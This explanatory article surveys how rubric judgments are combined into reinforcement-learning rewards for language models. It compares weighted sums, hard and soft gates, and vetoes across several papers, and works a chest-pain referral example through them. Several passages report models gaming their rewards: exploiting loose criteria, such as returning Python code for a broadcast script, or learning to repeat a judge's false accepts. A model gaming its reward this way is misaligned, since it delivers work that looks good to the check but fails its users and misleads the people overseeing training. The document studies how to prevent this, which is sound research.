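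An experiment could test the first two causes. The judge would give a separate verdict on every criterion, and a program would combine the same verdicts either as a weighted sum or in all-or-nothing groups, so that grouping could not affect how the judge reads the criteria. The researchers would train models both ways, once with the original rubrics and once with rubrics completed by people who had not seen the test criteria. Physicians would grade the replies. If training with the completed rubrics still made replies worse under the weighted sum but not under the groups, compensation would be the main cause. If completing the rubrics removed most of the damage under the weighted sum, the main cause would be the missing criteria.

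## Do gates and vetoes give better training rewards?

Developers tried to limit compensation in training rewards before they used rubrics, because a helpful answer to a dangerous request should not earn a high reward. Meta's chatbot Llama 2 had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each with scores from 0 to 1. *Llama 2* (2023) combines them with a switch:

- If the prompt has a tag marking it as risky, or the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
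- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

On an untagged prompt, a reply that scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety gets a reward of 0.10. If its safety score were 0.20, it would get a reward of 0.95. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. The tags cover some of the unsafe replies it missed.

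The switch is not an absolute veto, since an unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.14 beats a safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.05. But unsafe replies still get different scores, so training can favour the less unsafe ones.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, made harm a constraint. Their annotators marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which is a conjunctive rule, and ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. From these labels, the researchers trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, which is positive for harmful replies. Ideally, C would be at most zero for every reply, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. They therefore limited the average instead:

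maximise mean(R), subject to mean(C) + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin. Limiting the average cost lets harmless replies offset a harmful one. For example, four replies with costs of −1, −1, −1 and 2 have a mean cost of −0.25, so they satisfy the constraint when d is 0.

To enforce the limit, the algorithm trains the model on R − λC, raising λ when the average C is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. The reward at any moment is still a weighted sum, so enough helpfulness can outweigh the harm in a single reply. Three rounds of this training made the replies of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and less harmful, according to human evaluators. The method also balanced the two aims better than fixed weights did.

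Later work changed the constraint or how to enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three successors. One guarantees with high confidence that the model stays within the limit, another constrains the whole distribution of costs, and the third, SafeDPO, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty.

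### One set of verdicts, three rewards

Rubrics give developers many more criteria to combine. A hard gate sets the reward, or part of it, to zero when a required criterion fails. A soft gate only reduces the credit for other criteria. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a soft gate called GEAR, which adjusts the score of any criterion that depends on another:

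adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, q is the adjusted score of its prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails completely. This λ is unrelated to the multiplier in Safe RLHF. If a criterion has several prerequisites, GEAR multiplies their factors together. By default, λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for a criterion that applies only under some condition, such as a penalty for omitting a caveat that matters only if the reply gives clinical advice. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

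Suppose a chatbot in training writes four replies to the patient with chest pain. Replies A and B are the ones described at the start. Reply C refers the patient to hospital, but so indirectly that the judge scores it only 0.45 for referral. Reply D leaves out the referral and is mediocre in every other way. All five criteria have equal weight. The hard gate gives a reply zero if its referral score is below 0.5, and the soft gates treat referral as a prerequisite for the other four criteria.

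| Reply | Referral | Each other criterion | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Soft gate, λ = 0.2 | Soft gate, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.45 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Both kinds of gate rank B above A. The hard gate also gives C no credit, although C contains the referral. The soft gates give C most of the credit that B gets, or more.

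The soft gate has a weakness that the table doesn't show. If every reply in a set leaves out the referral, a soft gate with one value of λ shrinks all their rewards by the same factor, and GRPO cancels that reduction when it divides by the rewards' standard deviation. With only A and D in the set, the soft gate would give the model the same update as the weighted sum, which favours the more polished reply. The hard gate would give no update, so neither gate would teach the model to refer the patient.

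### Gates tested as part of a larger system

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a veto under which a reply that fails a critical criterion loses the reward from all the others, but gives no formula for it. The paper also describes functions that give diminishing credit for excelling on any one criterion.

They added their main veto after the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in early training runs. They examined replies with abnormally high rewards, sorted the exploits into types and wrote a rubric to detect them. They report that with this rubric, the sudden jumps in reward stopped and they could train for longer.

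Their finished model averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional understanding and following instructions, compared with 65.3 for the model they started from. The 5.2-point gain came from the whole system, which included more than 10,000 rubrics, filtered data and two stages of training, so it does not measure the effect of the veto alone.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give an exact rule for questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and a score below 0.5 counts as failed, while anything from 0.5 up to but not including 1 counts as partly met. The reward is

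reward = content mask × format mask × (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ)

The content mask is 0 if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and 1 otherwise. An answer that only partly meets one essential criterion can still keep its reward. The format mask is 0 if the answer gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

Before applying the content mask, the method stretches each criterion's scores across all answers to the same question, so that small differences count for more. This makes the gate depend on the other answers' scores. If one answer scores 0.95 on two essential criteria and others score higher on both, it counts as only partly meeting both and gets zero. If every answer scores 0.95 on both, every answer gets full marks on those criteria.

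Yu and colleagues compared this reward with one that checks only the final answer. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that reads images, on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The rubric reward did better on all three datasets, with 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. But besides the gate, the rubric reward adds criteria for intermediate steps, checks some of them with code, hides the image from the judge and stretches the scores, so the gate might account for much of the gain or none of it.

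*V-Rubrics* (2026) also combines a gate with other changes. Its reward is a weighted average of a final-answer score and a rubric score, and a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for both. For example, if the rubric lists describing an object that is not in the picture as a pitfall, a response that does this gets no credit even if its final answer is correct.

### A veto against exploitation

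*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a veto against averaging more directly. Its method adds criteria during training as the model finds ways to exploit the rubric. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring reply with an "anchor", a good reply that GPT-4.1 wrote beforehand. If the model's reply exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick.

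In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric asked only whether the reply was a script. The model returned Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. The reward is

reward = (share of all criteria met) × r₁ × … × rₙ

where each r is 1 if the reply meets one of the added anti-exploitation criteria and 0 if it does not. With ten criteria, a Python script that fails only the new one would get 0.9 under averaging and 0 under the veto.

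The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Arena-Hard 2.0 tests models on difficult user requests, and the other two benchmarks test how well they follow instructions. The FollowBench column uses that benchmark's strict measure.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Anti-exploitation criteria added, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
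| Anti-exploitation criteria added, with veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| The same, but without anchors | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

The veto beat averaging by one to two points on each benchmark. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the veto, but the judge wrote new criteria in response to what each model did, so the two runs ended up with different rubrics. The main comparison also used a single run of each method, and differences this small could partly be chance.

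The full method also adds sharper quality criteria when the judge finds no exploitation. Adding them raised the Arena-Hard score by 5.4 points, while switching from averaging to the veto raised it by 1.9, so better criteria seem to have mattered more there than the rule for combining them.

Without the anchors, the veto did worse than an ordinary averaged rubric on two of the three benchmarks. The anchors made the judge much better at detecting exploitation. When two stronger models audited its decisions, both agreed with 95.2% of those made with an anchor and only 65.3% of those made without one. Accuracy matters because a mistaken veto removes the whole reward from a reply that may contain no exploitation. However, comparing replies with the anchors and updating the rubrics made each training step 41% longer.

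### Gates on whole sets of replies

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, keep the rubric out of the reward altogether. Their reward measures how likely the model considers a reference answer after writing out its reasoning, with most weight on the words whose probability changes most with the reasoning. The rubric only decides whether the model learns from a set of replies. A set must pass two gates:

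- At least one reply in the set meets each criterion.
- Each of the top 25% of replies by reward meets at least 60% of the criteria.

If a set of replies fails either gate, the algorithm skips the update but returns to the question later. This prevents the model from learning to prefer the best of several useless replies. In one task, the model had to revise paragraphs of scientific papers in response to reviewers' comments. Without the gates, it sometimes stopped revising anything, yet the replies still got different rewards and training continued.

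Adding the gates raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 57.8% to 61.6% on paper revision and from 54.2% to 56.1% on medical questions. The gates made almost no difference on contract review (80.6 against 80.8 on a different measure). These comparisons show that the rubric helped, but they don't isolate the effect of gating, because the ungated reward did not use the rubric at all. To test the gating rule itself, Xu and colleagues also trained a model with the same rubric verdicts added to the reward as a graded score. That model did worse than the gated one on both paper revision and medical questions, and again stopped revising papers. This result could still depend on how much weight the rubric score had in the sum.

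These gates would not stop the chatbot from learning to write reply A. A meets 80% of the criteria on the five-criterion rubric, so it satisfies the second gate. If another reply in the set contains the referral, the set can pass, and A can still get the highest reward. The method protects against sets in which every reply fails. A developer who wants to rule out a particular failure would need a separate veto.

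### Soft gates against hard gates

The GEAR experiments most cleanly isolate the effect of the combining rule, because Lv and colleagues changed only how the verdicts became a reward. They trained two small models and kept the data, rubrics and number of sampled replies the same. Their hard gate used GEAR's list of prerequisites but gave a criterion no credit if its prerequisite failed. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law, and three training runs.

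| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Soft gate (GEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

GEAR's largest relative gain over the weighted sum was 15.5%, when Llama's score on a 500-question version of HealthBench rose from 54.1 to 62.5. GEAR also scored higher under HealthBench's official scoring, which itself adds up points, averaging 61.5 across the two models against 55.2 for the weighted sum. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of replies, people preferred the GEAR model's reply in 72.9% of those that were not ties.

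Much of the gain comes from knowing which criteria depend on which others. With the dependencies shuffled at random, the Qwen model scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly below the 56.7 it scored with the weighted sum. It scored 60.4 with the correct dependencies and a single value of λ, and 62.9 with the full version.

The researchers also tried writing each condition into the criterion's text, for example crediting the use of evidence only if the facts are right, and then taking an ordinary weighted sum. This raised the average score across both models and all three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR reached 73.3. Rewording the criteria therefore achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement without a new aggregation rule.

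The hard gate that did poorly here was very harsh. In cases where human annotators judged that the prerequisite held and the dependent criterion deserved its credit, the gate kept only 23% of that credit, compared with 65% for GEAR. A hard gate that made fewer mistakes might have beaten the weighted sum.

The hard gate in this experiment also removed credit only from dependent criteria, while the veto in *CARE* removes the whole reward. The two papers may have reached opposite results because their gates differed in number and quality. On HealthBench, the average rubric had about 11 criteria and 11 dependencies, so a noisy judge had many chances to remove credit wrongly. The vetoes in *CARE* target particular tricks, and the judge had an anchor to compare against. Shan and Shao observe a similar problem in systems that revise their own rubrics, where simpler gates tend to replace brittle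 ones.

None of these experiments compares a hard veto on one essential criterion with a soft gate on the same criterion while keeping the verdicts and the rubric fixed.

### What gates cost

A hard gate provides no training signal when every reply in a set fails it, which happens more often as the number of essential criteria grows. Suppose each reply has an independent 50% chance of meeting each essential criterion. With three such criteria, 12.5% of replies pass, and 34% of sets of eight replies contain none that pass. With six, 1.6% of replies pass, and 88% of sets contain none that pass.

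Yu and colleagues trained only on questions where at least one of eight answers from the original model got no credit on an essential criterion. This filter removes questions that are too easy but keeps those where every answer fails. Llama 2's switch avoids part of the problem by ranking unsafe replies on safety. If the judge gives graded scores, a rubric reward could do the same by giving a reply that fails the gate its score on the failed criterion. Reply C would then get 0.45 and reply A 0, so the model would learn to move towards a referral.

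False accepts are more dangerous. Suppose all eight replies in a set are like reply A, and the judge wrongly accepts a missing referral 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, 57% of such sets will contain at least one false accept. Under the weighted sum, the error raises a reply's reward from 0.80 to 1.00, and differences on other criteria can outweigh it. Under the hard gate, it raises the reward from 0 to 1.00 while every correctly judged reply gets 0, so the model learns to repeat whatever caused the error.

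The judge that Yu and colleagues trained for their reward was right on 95.0% of criteria in ordinary answers. With about three criteria per question, it got every verdict right on 87.3% of answers. It did worse on two other kinds of answers, with false-accept rates of 18.0% on those designed to fool it and 11.5% on those that discussed the problem without giving a final answer. Without the code checks, these rates rose to 21.2% and 15.1%, although accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed. A developer who tests a gate only on ordinary answers could miss the errors that a model will learn to exploit in training.

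Someone also has to decide which criteria are essential. Mislabeling a criterion changes its weight under a weighted sum, but can remove the whole reward under a gate. In the sodium bicarbonate question from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the formula and the safe dose are both essential. Under the rule of Yu and colleagues, a reply that recommends the safe dose without stating the formula would get zero, the same as a reply that recommends a dangerous dose. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to the model that writes the rubrics define essential criteria as "critical facts or safety checks", which can include both the formula and the dose.

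Yu and colleagues have several strong models propose criteria, keep those that most of the models include, and check that a trusted reference answer meets every essential one. Xu and colleagues also check their criteria against the reference answer. Checking against the reference catches criteria that would reject a correct answer, but it cannot reveal an essential criterion that nobody proposed. Lv and colleagues had people audit 180 of GEAR's dependencies, and 91.7% were valid, but the audit did not count any that GEAR had missed. If a medical rubric omits the emergency referral, or lists it without marking it as essential, reply A can still get a high reward.
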